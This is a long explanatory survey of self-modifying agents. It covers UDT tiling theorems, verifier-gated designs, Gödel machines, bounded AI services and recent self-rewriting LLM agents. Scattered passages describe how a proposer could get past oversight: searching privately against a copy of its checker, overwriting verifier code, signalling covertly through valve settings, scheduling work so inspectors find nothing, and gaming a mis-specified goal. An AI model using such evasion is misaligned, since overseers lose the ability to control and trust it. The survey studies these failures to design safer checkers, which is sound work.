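An earlier post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, outlines conditions under which an expected utility maximizer might tile. It notes that logical inductors meet some of these conditions in the limit, but warns that its proof may have serious problems. Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT when they wrote *Understanding Trust*, and they offer their own proofs as mathematical sketches.

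Their formal model treats a policy as a collection of policy-points, each pairing an observation with an action. A self-modifying action forces the policy to contain certain policy-points. Each such action has an imitation, which looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. If the action is a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, the imitation is the robot pretending to do so.

The effective policy removes every self-modification from a policy but keeps the outward behavior. Suppose the tank controller's policy is to rewrite itself at noon so that it opens the valve fully at three o'clock. In the effective policy, the controller only appears to rewrite itself at noon, and at three it opens the valve fully without having been modified. If the action at three were also a self-modification, we would repeat the procedure. Demski and colleagues assume that the procedure always ends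 and leads to a single result, which rules out endless loops of modifications and conflicts between them.

They also need the decision problem to be fair. A fair problem may penalize an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk elsewhere, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because otherwise an environment could penalize an agent simply for keeping its decision theory. Their condition, policy fairness, requires any two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility.

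The theorem for UDT 1.1 follows almost immediately. The effective policy of any self-modifying policy contains no self-modifications, so it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy and, by fairness, the same expected utility. Every policy that modifies the agent thus has an equally good alternative that doesn't, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

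Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles every future choice in one enormous calculation, so the agent at one time never has to trust itself at another. This goes against the Vingean principle.

Fairness also excludes a common reason for building a successor, which is speed. A policy in this model produces an action for each observation instantly, so a rewrite that only made the agent faster would have no value. The theorem shows that UDT 1.1 has no reason to abandon its rule, but it is little help in deciding when an agent should approve a more capable machine.

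### A theorem that assumes away bad coordination

UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately and can be uncertain about the others, which fits the Vingean principle better. To rule out cases like the two buttons, Demski and colleagues first assume a condition they call policy coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action when the agent evaluates it separately. The two buttons violate this condition when q is 0.8, because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but a single green press looks worse than a single red one.

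With policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to every ordinary action. Its actual policy then takes m there.
2. By fairness, the effective version of this policy is equally good overall.
3. By policy coordination, the effective policy's action at that observation looks at least as good as m.
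4. That action is an ordinary one, since effective policies contain no self-modifications. This contradicts the assumption in step 1.

The agent in this proof trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it has no coordination problems. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and want the agent's trust to come from reasoning about how it makes decisions.

### How an agent can trust its own rule

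Their main theorem has the same conclusion but replaces policy fairness and policy coordination with five assumptions. We can state them for an agent that chooses at noon and again at three o'clock, although the formal model does not require the choices to be in any particular order.

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action fixes exactly one other choice. It cannot alter itself or force a further self-modification.
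- **Fine-grained fairness.** Modifying oneself at noon has the same expected utility as performing the imitation at noon and then taking, at three, the action that the modification would have forced.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Among all combinations of a noon action and a three o'clock action, one has the highest expected utility. If the agent supposes only that it will take "the three o'clock action from the best combination", without knowing which action this is, and picks its noon action accordingly, it must expect at least as much utility as the best combination offers. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.)
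- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the three o'clock action that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best combination.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that at three it will take whatever action its calculation then ranks highest. It need not know which action that will be.

Now let m be a self-modifying action at noon that forces the action f at three. The proof starts with the expected utility of m and shows that some ordinary action is at least as good:

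1. The expected utility of m equals that of imitating m at noon and taking f at three, by fine-grained fairness.
2. This is at most the expected utility of the best ordinary action at noon combined with f at three, since the imitation is one of the ordinary actions.
3. This is at most the expected utility of the best combination, in which the agent can choose the three o'clock action as well.
4. This is at most what the agent expects from the best ordinary action at noon combined with "the three o'clock action from the best combination", by faith in joint argmax.
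5. By action coordination, the agent can replace that description with "the three o'clock action that looks best by itself" without changing the expected utility.
6. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent already expects to take that action, so the description adds no information. The result is simply the expected utility of the best ordinary action at noon.

The self-modification m is therefore no better than the best ordinary action. This argument satisfies the Vingean principle.

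Action coordination still excludes the bad case with two buttons, where the agent expects its other press to be red, so red looks best by itself even though green belongs to the best combination. If the agent gives only probability 0.1 to the other press being red, green is best by itself and also belongs to the best combination, so the assumption holds.

An appendix gives another version of the theorem with a stricter coordination assumption, which requires that learning one choice never changes which action is best at the other. The button example violates this assumption even when the agent is optimistic, because learning that the other press was red would make red the better choice. This helps explain why Demski and colleagues prefer the main version.

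### Knowing how good a future choice will be

Demski and colleagues find faith in joint argmax the most troubling assumption. It requires the agent to know exactly how good its later choice will be, or to overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Eisenstat's theorem used a similar condition but required it to hold only in the limit.

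Suppose the assumption fails slightly in the two-button example, and the agent is only 95 percent sure that its calculation in the second round will favor green. Pressing green now is then worth 0.95 × $10 = $9.50. If the agent can press green and also fix its second press as green, it expects the full $10. It therefore prefers to rewire itself, and the 50-cent difference comes entirely from its 5 percent doubt about its later choice.

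Demski and colleagues also consider the limit on self-modification severe. A modification that fixes one choice is a much smaller change than replacing an entire controller. They expect that later theorems can relax the limit considerably, but that some restriction will remain for learning agents, because they cannot find out from experience whether a permanent change was good.

The formal model also treats every self-modification as certain to work. Demski's second tiling paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops this assumption. According to his *understanding trust project update* of January 2026, the new paper no longer puts self-modifying actions in a separate class with known effects. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its circuits while doing something unrelated, but Demski describes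 the paper as an incremental improvement. The paper grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that UDT agents might "communicate" with other instances of themselves. In notes on the writing process (abramdemski, 2025), Demski reports that his first informal proof was wrong and that he restarted the formal version several times.

### A repair for agents with limited computation

An agent that has not finished its calculations cannot simply follow UDT, because UDT relies on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary. The agent would commit to whatever looked good under those beliefs.

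Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it has since worked out unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased. The agent does not know the bias, and every bias is equally likely, but it sees some practice flips before the real one. How it should use them depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

- Omega may consider only what the agent would do after the practice flips it actually saw. The agent should then estimate the probability h of heads from those flips. Paying gains $100 with probability 1 − h and loses $10 with probability h, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11.
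- Omega may instead consider all the practice flips the agent could have seen, and pay the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. The agent should then always pay. Before any flips, tails has probability ½, so each case in which the agent would pay adds $50 to its expected winnings, weighted by that case's probability. It costs at most $10, weighted in the same way.

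UDT therefore uses the evidence exactly when Omega uses it to make the prediction. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, but they have not yet found a precise condition that guarantees this.

It is also unclear what should count as an observation for an agent that learns by thinking. One proposal is to use the agent's complete list of beliefs. A policy then assigns an action to each possible list, and UDT has to weigh the lists by their probabilities. A logical inductor cannot do this. On any given day it assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that states all of those probabilities is longer than any of the sentences that have one, so it has no probability itself.

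Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, Bayesian logical induction, assigns probabilities to these long sentences. The shorter sentences keep their market prices, apart from rounding. The long ones must satisfy two main conditions:

- If the agent supposes that a certain list will be its price list on a later day, it must give each sentence the price on that list.
- Today's price for a sentence must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probability of each list.

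The old controller's estimate for its unfinished heat calculation was an average of this kind. Under these conditions, moving from today's prices to tomorrow's is an ordinary update on a new observation, tomorrow's price list.

The conditions also allow an absurd solution in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and so gives any change probability zero. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal needs further conditions. One is that the expected value of A + B should equal the sum of the expected values of A and B. Another, suggested by Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general statement should believe its instances to a similar degree, even when these are very long. They conjecture that conditions like these would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, but they have not proved one. Demski's earlier work with Soto produced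 a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

### Learning how good one's choices are

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned manuscript from 2026, claims to close the gap by letting the agent learn. It shows no sign of peer review, so its proofs need independent checking.

The manuscript first assumes that the agent may underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. The inequalities in the main theorem then show that no self-modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. The error does not grow in the remaining steps, as in the example where a 50-cent shortfall led to a 50-cent preference for self-modification.

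The manuscript's next case is an agent that repeatedly faces the same pair of choices. The agent tests hypotheses of the form "this combination of actions yields at least this much value" and tracks how well they do. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published this design in 2023. Let v be the value of the best combination and w the value of the one the agent picks in a given round. The claim is that the average of v − w over all rounds so far approaches zero. If the best combination is clearly better than the rest, the share of rounds in which the agent picks it approaches 100 percent.

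Action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure can also hold only approximately for such an agent, and each approximation adds its own error. The manuscript argues that these errors also vanish on average, provided that the agent's value estimates track the rewards it receives and its probabilities are accurate in the long run. The probabilities need to be accurate only on the questions that matter for the agent's choices.

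The basic version of the result also assumes that the agent's choices are independent of one another. A counterexample in the manuscript shows why this is needed. If the agent's other choice is good, option A is worth 0.9 and option B is worth 0.8. If the other choice is bad, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.1. A is better in both cases, but if A always occurs with the bad choice and B with the good one, the agent gets 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Taking both boxes is better whatever the closed box contains, but agents who take both usually find the closed box empty. The independence condition therefore excludes some of the correlations that UDT was supposed to handle.

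The manuscript offers two ways to do without independence. One is for the agent to settle for an arrangement in which the action it takes is the best response to every other possible choice. The agent then has no reason, on average, to modify itself, but it may miss a better arrangement.

Alternatively, the agent can commit to trying every combination infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It then learns directly what each combination is worth, as long as the average payoffs stay constant. It can also learn the value of a self-modification without performing it. By fine-grained fairness, that value equals the value of imitating the modification and then making the forced choice, and the agent can try both steps.

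The commitment to explore is a weak point because an agent that maximizes expected utility may want to remove it, as Everitt and colleagues noted. The theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only modifications that fix a single choice, and giving up exploration would change many choices. The theorem's guarantee also covers only the average error, so it allows occasional large errors. If the agent wrongly preferred to modify itself in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the average error would still approach zero, even if one of those rounds determined who controls the valve.

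## A fixed checker with an unconstrained proposer

The theorems on decision theories concern whether an agent would keep its own choices unchanged, and they assume that it knows a good deal about how it makes them. Builders can assume less by dividing the system in two. They keep a small checker fixed and let everything else, the proposer, change. The proposer may be a large learned program that nobody understands, as long as it can act only through proposals that the checker accepts.

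### A suggester and a verifier

Fallenstein and Soares call the proposer a suggester and the checker a verifier. Their system also has a fallback, which assigns a default action f(o) to every observation o. The suggester takes the observation and returns either an error or an action a with a formal proof, in a theory T, of the sentence

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. If utility is 1 when the tank stays below 100 °C and 0 otherwise, EU(o, a) is the probability of G. The verifier checks the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the system takes action a, and otherwise it takes f(o). The verifier never calculates an expected utility, so EU only has to be defined in the language of T, whereas the suggester and the fallback must be runnable programs.

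If the verifier works correctly and T proves only true sentences of this form, the system does at least as well as its fallback in expectation, whatever it observes. This is because it departs from the fallback only when T has proved that the departure is at least as good. The result does not depend on how the suggester works, so the suggester may be mistaken or even hostile.

This guarantee is only a minimum. If the fallback keeps the tank cool with probability 0.75, a suggester that has found an action with probability 0.95 may still offer one with probability 0.76. Fallenstein and Soares borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A harmless fallback and a sound verifier make the system almost certainly not destructive. For it to be probably beneficial as well, the builders have to choose a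 suggester they hope will find something better than the fallback.

Because the guarantee holds for every suggester, the builders can let the suggester rewrite itself any number of times. The Löbian obstacle does not prevent this, since the system never has to approve the new suggester. The builders have already approved all possible suggesters, relying on their own belief that T is sound. If they instead treated each rewrite as an action that needs a proof, the obstacle would return, even if an identical verifier checked the new suggester's suggestions.

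Fallenstein and Soares model a single decision, but a tank controller makes a new one every second, and the value of an action depends on what the controller does next. If the definition of EU refers to the proposals the verifier will accept later, T again has to trust its own future proofs. The builders can avoid this by having the verifier assume that the fallback takes over after each action.

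Suppose that once the valve is fully open, the temperature rises by at most another 5 °C before it falls. The verifier accepts a setting for the next second only with a proof that the tank will stay at or below 94 °C during that second. If no further proof arrives, the valve opens fully and the tank reaches at most 99 °C. The builders can show by induction that the tank never overheats, and they can replace the suggester at any second. The suggester can keep the valve shut for ten minutes if it supplies a proof for each second in turn. However, it cannot let the tank reach 97 °C, even if it alone can predict that a lull will follow.

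### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a related design in which no part of the software stays fixed. One part of the machine's initial program deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method. The other part searches for proofs about the whole machine. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the costs and rewards, the laws of probability, the utility function, the initial program, and whatever the builders know about the environment.

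The machine improves itself as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each of them can also write a candidate for the machine's new code.
2. These small programs can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as "append this axiom" or "apply this rule to these two lines". An invalid step therefore cannot enter a proof, and checking is trivial.
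3. The machine tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. A target theorem states that switching to the new code at a certain time has higher expected utility than continuing to run the present program.
4. If that time has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the new code. The new code may overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

To find proofs, the searcher gives each small program a share of the running time that depends on the program's length. If some program would find a proof in N steps, the search takes at most a constant times N steps. The constant can be enormous. A 50-bit program gets a share of 2^−50, which makes the constant about 10^15. Schmidhuber regards this method as a starting point, because the machine may later find a provably better way to search.

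He proves that every such switch is globally optimal, meaning that switching now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find something else. This holds because running the present program includes continuing to search, so its utility already accounts for any better code the machine would find later. Suppose code A has a utility of 10, and in an hour the machine would find code B, which has a utility of 12, but the delay reduces utility by 1. Continuing then has a utility of 11, so the target theorem for A is false. A machine with a sound theory cannot prove it, and so waits for B.

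Target theorems are hard to prove because a proof about A must also account for everything the machine might find instead. The machine ignores any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem.

The optimality is also relative to the initial axioms, the utility function and the proof searcher. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent. The machine's theory also has to be sound for a switch to be an improvement in the real world.

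### Upgrading the checker

A fixed checker may eventually hold the system back because it is slow or because its theory cannot prove some useful changes safe. Suppose a suggester-verifier system wants to install a successor of the same kind, with its own suggester, verifier and fallback. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that the installation meets the old system's criterion if T proves four things:

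- The successor takes either its fallback action or an action that its own theory T′ proves to be at least as good.
- The successor's fallback is at least as good as the old system's.
- Whatever T′ proves about such comparisons is true.
- The action really does install the successor.

The old system can usually establish the first condition by reading the successor's code. Soares relaxes the last condition, because cosmic rays, hardware failures or other agents could interfere with the installation. The old system then has to show only that, allowing for failure, the attempt is worth at least as much as the old fallback, even if the successor never does better than its own fallback. For example, suppose the old fallback is worth 0.90, the new fallback 0.95 and a botched installation 0.50. If the installation fails with probability p, the attempt is worth 0.95 − 0.45p, so the system may go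 ahead if p is at most 1/9.

These conditions can hold in a simple world, such as Soares's example of Botworld, a simulated grid of robots that can build and program one another. A robot that knows the rules can prove which program it will run at the next step and which program a robot it builds will run.

The remaining condition, that any such comparison T′ proves is true, is a reflection axiom. So when T′ is T, the Löbian obstacle blocks the upgrade, except in the useless case where T already proves that no action is worse than the new fallback.

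The Gödel machine faces the same obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as a suggester-verifier system whose fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. The obstacle still allows some rewrites of the proof searcher and checker, and these show how far the machine can modify itself.

Suppose the new checker gives the same verdicts at the same moments as the old one but uses less electricity, and the machine otherwise behaves exactly as before. The machine can prove this by comparing the two programs. It doesn't need to prove that the verdicts are right, because any mistakes would be the same in both cases. The rewrite is strictly better because it uses less electricity.

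A faster proof search is harder to justify. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort. But the main benefit of a faster search is that the machine adopts acceptable rewrites sooner. To count this as a benefit, the machine has to assume that acceptable rewrites are improvements, which requires a reflection axiom for its own theory.

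The machine can also avoid the obstacle when waiting loses reward that it can never recover. Schmidhuber's example is an environment that rewards the machine for repeatedly pressing a lever. Suppose each press earns 1, the maximum per step, and 100 steps remain. If the present program would spend the first step preparing, it can earn at most 99, whatever it proves or adopts later. A rewrite that starts pressing at once earns 100. The target theorem therefore follows without any assumption about later proofs. But the new program no longer needs to search for proofs, so the machine may stop improving itself. Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments the machine would delete its proof searcher.

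The obstacle therefore applies only to changes that rely on the new checker's judgement. An upgrade that lets the checker accept more proposals is such a change, because its value depends on those proposals being good. The builders can still install it if they trust the new theory themselves. The system can thus improve its proposer on its own, but it needs outside approval to strengthen its checker.

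### Failures that a valid proof does not prevent

The safety claim still depends on what the checker tests. Suppose the builders define the goal as "the thermometer reads below 100 °C". A design that cools the thermometer instead of the tank would then have a valid proof. If they define the temperature correctly but forget about pressure, the proposer could find a design that keeps the tank cool by overfilling it. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not repair such a mistake, because it can change its utility function only if the change is provably better according to the old one.

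A faulty checker is easier to guard against, since a proof checker can be short enough for people to examine line by line. But a single bug may let the suggester "prove" anything. For example, if the verifier reads only the first million lines of each proof, the suggester can put an invalid step on the next line. Schmidhuber also notes that physical machines make errors, so a realistic Gödel machine would have to treat its theorems as true with some probability.

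A real suggester can also affect the world without going through the verifier, because it is a process running on a computer. In the mathematical model it is only a function that returns an answer, like the theorem-proving assistant in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, which is allowed to think but not act. If a real suggester never finishes, the system may never reach its fallback, so it needs a time limit. If it shares memory with the verifier, it may overwrite the verifier's code. If it has a network connection, it can send messages that no proof covers.

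Even the accepted actions can carry information. Suppose 16 valve settings are provably safe for the tank at each second, and someone outside can read the valve's position. A suggester that chooses among the 16 can send 4 bits a second, or about 43 kilobytes a day. The builders could prevent this by having the verifier pick one of the safe settings at random, but the system would then lose much of the benefit of a clever suggester.

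Finally, two changes may each be safe alone but harmful together. Suppose the tank normally runs at 80 °C. One proposal saves coolant, another preheats the ingredients, and each warms the tank by up to 12 °C. Either change alone leads to at most 92 °C, but both together could lead to 104 °C. A checker that compares each proposal only with the old system would accept both. It has to check the second proposal against a system that already includes the first, or give each part a fixed allowance for warming the tank, such as 9 °C.

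### One mistake in 10,000

Many useful properties are hard to state exactly, let alone prove. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests estimating and minimizing the probability of failure where proof is too difficult. A statistical checker might run each design in a simulated factory and reject those that look dangerous. It will sometimes make mistakes, and it has many chances to make them because a self-improving system proposes many designs.

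Suppose the checker wrongly passes one harmful design in 10,000, and the proposer submits 10,000 harmful designs. If the mistakes are independent, the checker catches all the designs with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

The chance that at least one harmful design passes is therefore about 63 percent. With 1,000 harmful designs it would be about 10 percent, and with 100,000 it would be over 99.99 percent. To keep the chance at 1 percent over 10,000 harmful designs, the checker could wrongly pass only about one harmful design in a million.

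These figures depend on the number of harmful proposals, so a careful proposer greatly reduces the risk. If only one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the system can make ten million proposals before its chance of failure reaches 63 percent. A second checker with the same error rate would reduce the chance of failure over 10,000 harmful designs to about 0.01 percent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. Two checkers that learned from the same simulated factory would probably miss many of the same dangers.

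A checker's error rate on ordinary designs is a poor measure of its reliability against a proposer that searches for designs it will accept. Suppose the checker always gives the same verdict on the same design, and one harmful design in 10,000 gets through. A proposer that keeps trying new harmful designs until one passes needs about 10,000 attempts on average. If the checker also returns a score, the proposer can start from the harmful design with the best score and vary it, which may take far fewer attempts. If the proposer has its own copy of the checker, it can run the whole search privately and submit only a design it knows will pass, so the builders would see just one proposal and its acceptance.

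This can happen even if the proposer isn't hostile. Suppose only one proposal in 100,000 is safe and the rest are harmful. The checker always passes the safe one, but it also passes about ten of the harmful ones. About ten of every eleven accepted designs are then harmful. A proposer that learns from its accepted designs would mostly learn to produce harmful designs that the checker passes.

A correct proof checker with a sound theory passes no design that violates the specification, however many designs the proposer tries. Passing one would require a proof that the design meets the specification, and a sound theory has no proofs of false sentences. A proposer searching for designs the checker will accept is therefore searching for designs that meet the specification, which is what the builders want if the specification is right.

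If the specification is wrong, the same search finds designs that exploit the error. The design that cools the thermometer passes every time, rather than one time in 10,000, however carefully the proof is checked. Statistical tests might reveal the hot tank by accident, since a simulation can include facts that nobody thought to write into the goal. The builders could use a proof for the properties they can define and tests for the rest. Requiring a design to pass both never lets through more harmful designs than requiring only one, but it may reject more good ones.

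### Bounded services instead of one proposer

The designs so far put few limits on what the proposer can do or know. K. Eric Drexler, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested dividing the capable part of the system into narrow specialists. His *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) considers an AI system that can improve AI systems but that nobody understands. ("MDL" stands for "minimum description length".) The builders have it produce the smallest program that can still learn in general. This program should lack vocabulary, facts about the world and detailed plans, because they take up space and are not needed for learning. The builders then teach each copy of the program one subject, such as aircraft design. They can restart a copy from a saved state after each task so that it does not accumulate other knowledge.

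Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extends this into a general picture of AI development called comprehensive AI services. AI research consists of many tasks that AI systems can increasingly do. If specialized services do all of them, AI technology can improve itself rapidly without any single system rewriting its own code. Drexler argues that such services could together do whatever a self-modifying agent could, leaving little reason to build one. People would still set concrete goals, with help from models that predict what humans would approve of.

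The tank controller's successor problem changes when the work is divided among services. One service forecasts the temperature, another plans valve settings, a third tests new planners and a fourth installs those that pass. No service has to trust a copy of itself, and the builders can describe each one's task. Each service can also be very good at its task without having a goal for the whole factory.

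In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues make a similar case for systems of AI agents. They want builders to deliberately limit what each agent can observe, compute and do, and to connect the agents through interfaces that people can monitor. For example, an office assistant should not give one agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted communication together, because instructions on a malicious page could then lead the agent to send the data out. For high-risk work, Hyland and colleagues want to separate planning from execution and, as with a fixed checker, proposal from approval.

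They argue that this makes verification easier, because people can test each part against a narrow description of its inputs, outputs and permissions. In the tank example, if each part may warm the tank by at most 9 °C, the builders can prove in one line that the temperature stays at or below 98 °C. They can then replace either part with any other that stays within its limit. But this keeps the tank safe only because somebody worked out which limits are enough. Testing each part separately would not have revealed that the two changes together would overheat the tank.

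This problem is harder for goals, because a system may pursue a goal that none of its parts has. Suppose the factory's planning service proposes whatever scores best, the installation service carries it out, and a scheduler feeds the results into the next round of planning. Together they form a loop that keeps records, learns from failure and steers the factory toward high scores over months. If a safety inspection lowers the score, the loop may learn to schedule work so that inspectors find nothing, even though each service does only its own task. Adding more services would not help unless one of them could detect and stop this pattern.

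Drexler warned in 2015 that builders might compose safe components into risky systems. In a later report, he argues that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent that maximizes utility, and that people can easily disrupt collusion between AI systems. He also says that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior need further study. This is a considerable gap in the proposal, because the claim that services are safer than an agent depends on the services not combining into one.

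Hyland and colleagues likewise accept that many interacting agents may be harder to predict than one model. They argue that people can read the messages between agents more easily than the internal activity of a large neural network, and have long experience with institutions that restrain limited and self-interested members. This is plausible as long as the messages mean what they appear to mean. But visible signals can carry hidden information, as the valve settings did at 4 bits a second.

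Coordination creates another difficulty. Hyland and colleagues point out that an orchestrator, the part that assigns tasks to the others, could become as powerful as the single system it was supposed to replace. They suggest giving it a narrow mandate, using several orchestrators that check one another, and referring safety-critical decisions to people. Some work, such as open-ended research, is also hard to divide, and they accept that a bounded system may achieve less with the same computation. Competitors unwilling to accept lower performance would have a reason to give the orchestrator more freedom.

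In Drexler's picture, one of the services develops new services. It can change what every other part does, so it is hard to describe narrowly. A checker has to approve its output before anyone installs it, and if the checker can also be redeveloped, the builders again have to decide who may approve a new one.

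## Experiments with systems that rewrite some of their parts

Since 2024, several research groups have built systems in which a language model rewrites part of the software it runs in. These systems evaluate a change by scoring the changed version on test problems, without proving that the change is an improvement. They can therefore accept bad changes, as calculated earlier for statistical checkers. Each system also keeps some parts fixed, which limits what its results can show.

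*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides such agents into a foundation model, which is a large neural network trained on broad data, and a scaffold, which is the software around it, including the prompts, memory, tools and logic that chooses the next step. Retraining the model is slow but gives lasting gains, while changes to the scaffold are quick and easy to undo. The recent systems described here change only the scaffold. A tank controller built this way could rewrite its instructions, records and planning routine, but would always consult the same neural network.

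### Systems before large language models

In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code that it could modify and test. Ren and colleagues write that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s automated part of this work by undoing self-modifications that had not led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward.

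*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), by Eric Nivel and others, describes a system that starts from a small program called a seed. The designers write the system's top-level goals into the seed and set limits on how the system may develop. The system then learns models of itself and its surroundings, and keeps each model as long as its predictions remain accurate. The work was part of a European project on humanoids that learn social skills by observation, and the test task was an interview between avatars. The experiment measured whether the system could learn a skill by watching people. Because the designers had fixed the system's goals, the experiment did not test whether it would keep them if it could change them.

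### Gödel Agent

In *Gödel Agent* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues let a language model read and overwrite its own program while the program is running. The agent starts with four basic actions:

- It can read its current code.
- It can run its current method on a set of validation problems and see the score.
- It can replace any part of its code, including the part that decides what to replace.
- It can call its improvement routine again.

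The agent can change how it solves problems and how it improves itself, but the language model, the validation problems and the scoring stay fixed. No separate checker approves a change. New code takes effect in the next round, and the agent uses its score to decide whether to continue or go back to an earlier version.

The main experiment used GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI released in 2022. Gödel Agent began with a prompt to reason step by step and had up to 30 rounds to improve. On mathematics problems in several languages, the starting method scored 28.0 percent and the improved agent scored 64.2 percent. A competing method, in which a fixed procedure searches for better agents, scored 53.4 percent. On graduate-level science questions the two methods were practically equal, at 34.9 and 34.6 percent. An unrestricted version of Gödel Agent reached 90.6 percent on the mathematics problems,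 mainly because it had started using stronger models.

The agent made a more inventive change for the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. After failing six times to get better answers from the language model, it replaced the code that used the model with an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle.

Yin and colleagues also ran 100 trials on the mathematics problems to see how often self-modification went wrong. Performance fell temporarily in 92 trials, and the final agent was worse than the original in 14. Four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged its improvement routine and could no longer repair itself. Temporary losses do little harm on a set of validation problems, but a controller that tested its changes on a real tank could overheat it before finding a better design.

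### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and others, takes its aim from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out, relaxes the requirement of proof to empirical validation. The system improves agents that write code, and keeps an archive of the agents it has produced. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
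2. A fixed prompt shows a language model the parent's code and the record of a task it attempted, and asks for one improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the copy on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works.

The archive also keeps agents with middling scores, because a later agent may be able to use an idea from one of them. Agents can change their own code, but the language model, the tests, and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents stay fixed.

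On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The other main test was SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in real software. Its widely used Verified version has since lost credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These flaws make the size of the SWE-bench gain hard to interpret, though the Polyglot result suggests that some of the improvement was real.

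### Why a fixed improver is a limitation

In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trace a limit of the Darwin Gödel Machine to the prompt in step 2, which determines what kind of improvement the system looks for. The system cannot change this prompt.

The limitation matters less for programming. Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the test problems also gets better at carrying out changes to itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. The designers could add another system to improve the improver, but that system would also be fixed, and so would the last system in any longer chain.

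Zhang and colleagues instead put both jobs into one editable program, which they call a hyperagent. One part, the task agent, solves problems, and another, the meta agent, rewrites the program, including its own code. Both start out very simple. The task agent calls the language model once and returns its answer. The meta agent has a command line, a file editor, the results of earlier tests and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

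The rest of the design follows the Darwin Gödel Machine. A parent from the archive produces a modified version of itself, the system tests the new version, and any version that runs goes into the archive. A low score does not exclude a hyperagent, but makes it less likely to become a parent. If a hyperagent has score a and n working children, and the three best scores in the archive average m, its chance of selection is proportional to

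1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n).

Suppose m is 0.6 and two hyperagents have no children. The one with a score of 0.6 has a weight of 0.5, and the one with a score of 0.4 has a weight of about 0.12. Once the better one has three children, its weight falls to 0.125, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. So the system keeps trying weaker versions that it has not yet explored.

The hyperagent cannot change the test problems, the scoring, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the selection rule. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no general internet access, and each round has a time limit. The meta agent can propose any change to its own program, but the system judges these changes by the same criteria throughout.

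### What the hyperagents gained

The hyperagents did about as well on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed them for programming. Their score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent.

Two other tasks show the effect of an editable improver more clearly. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robot training, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During development the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test the agent had to write a reward function for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median scores over five runs on problems the agents had not seen.

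| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
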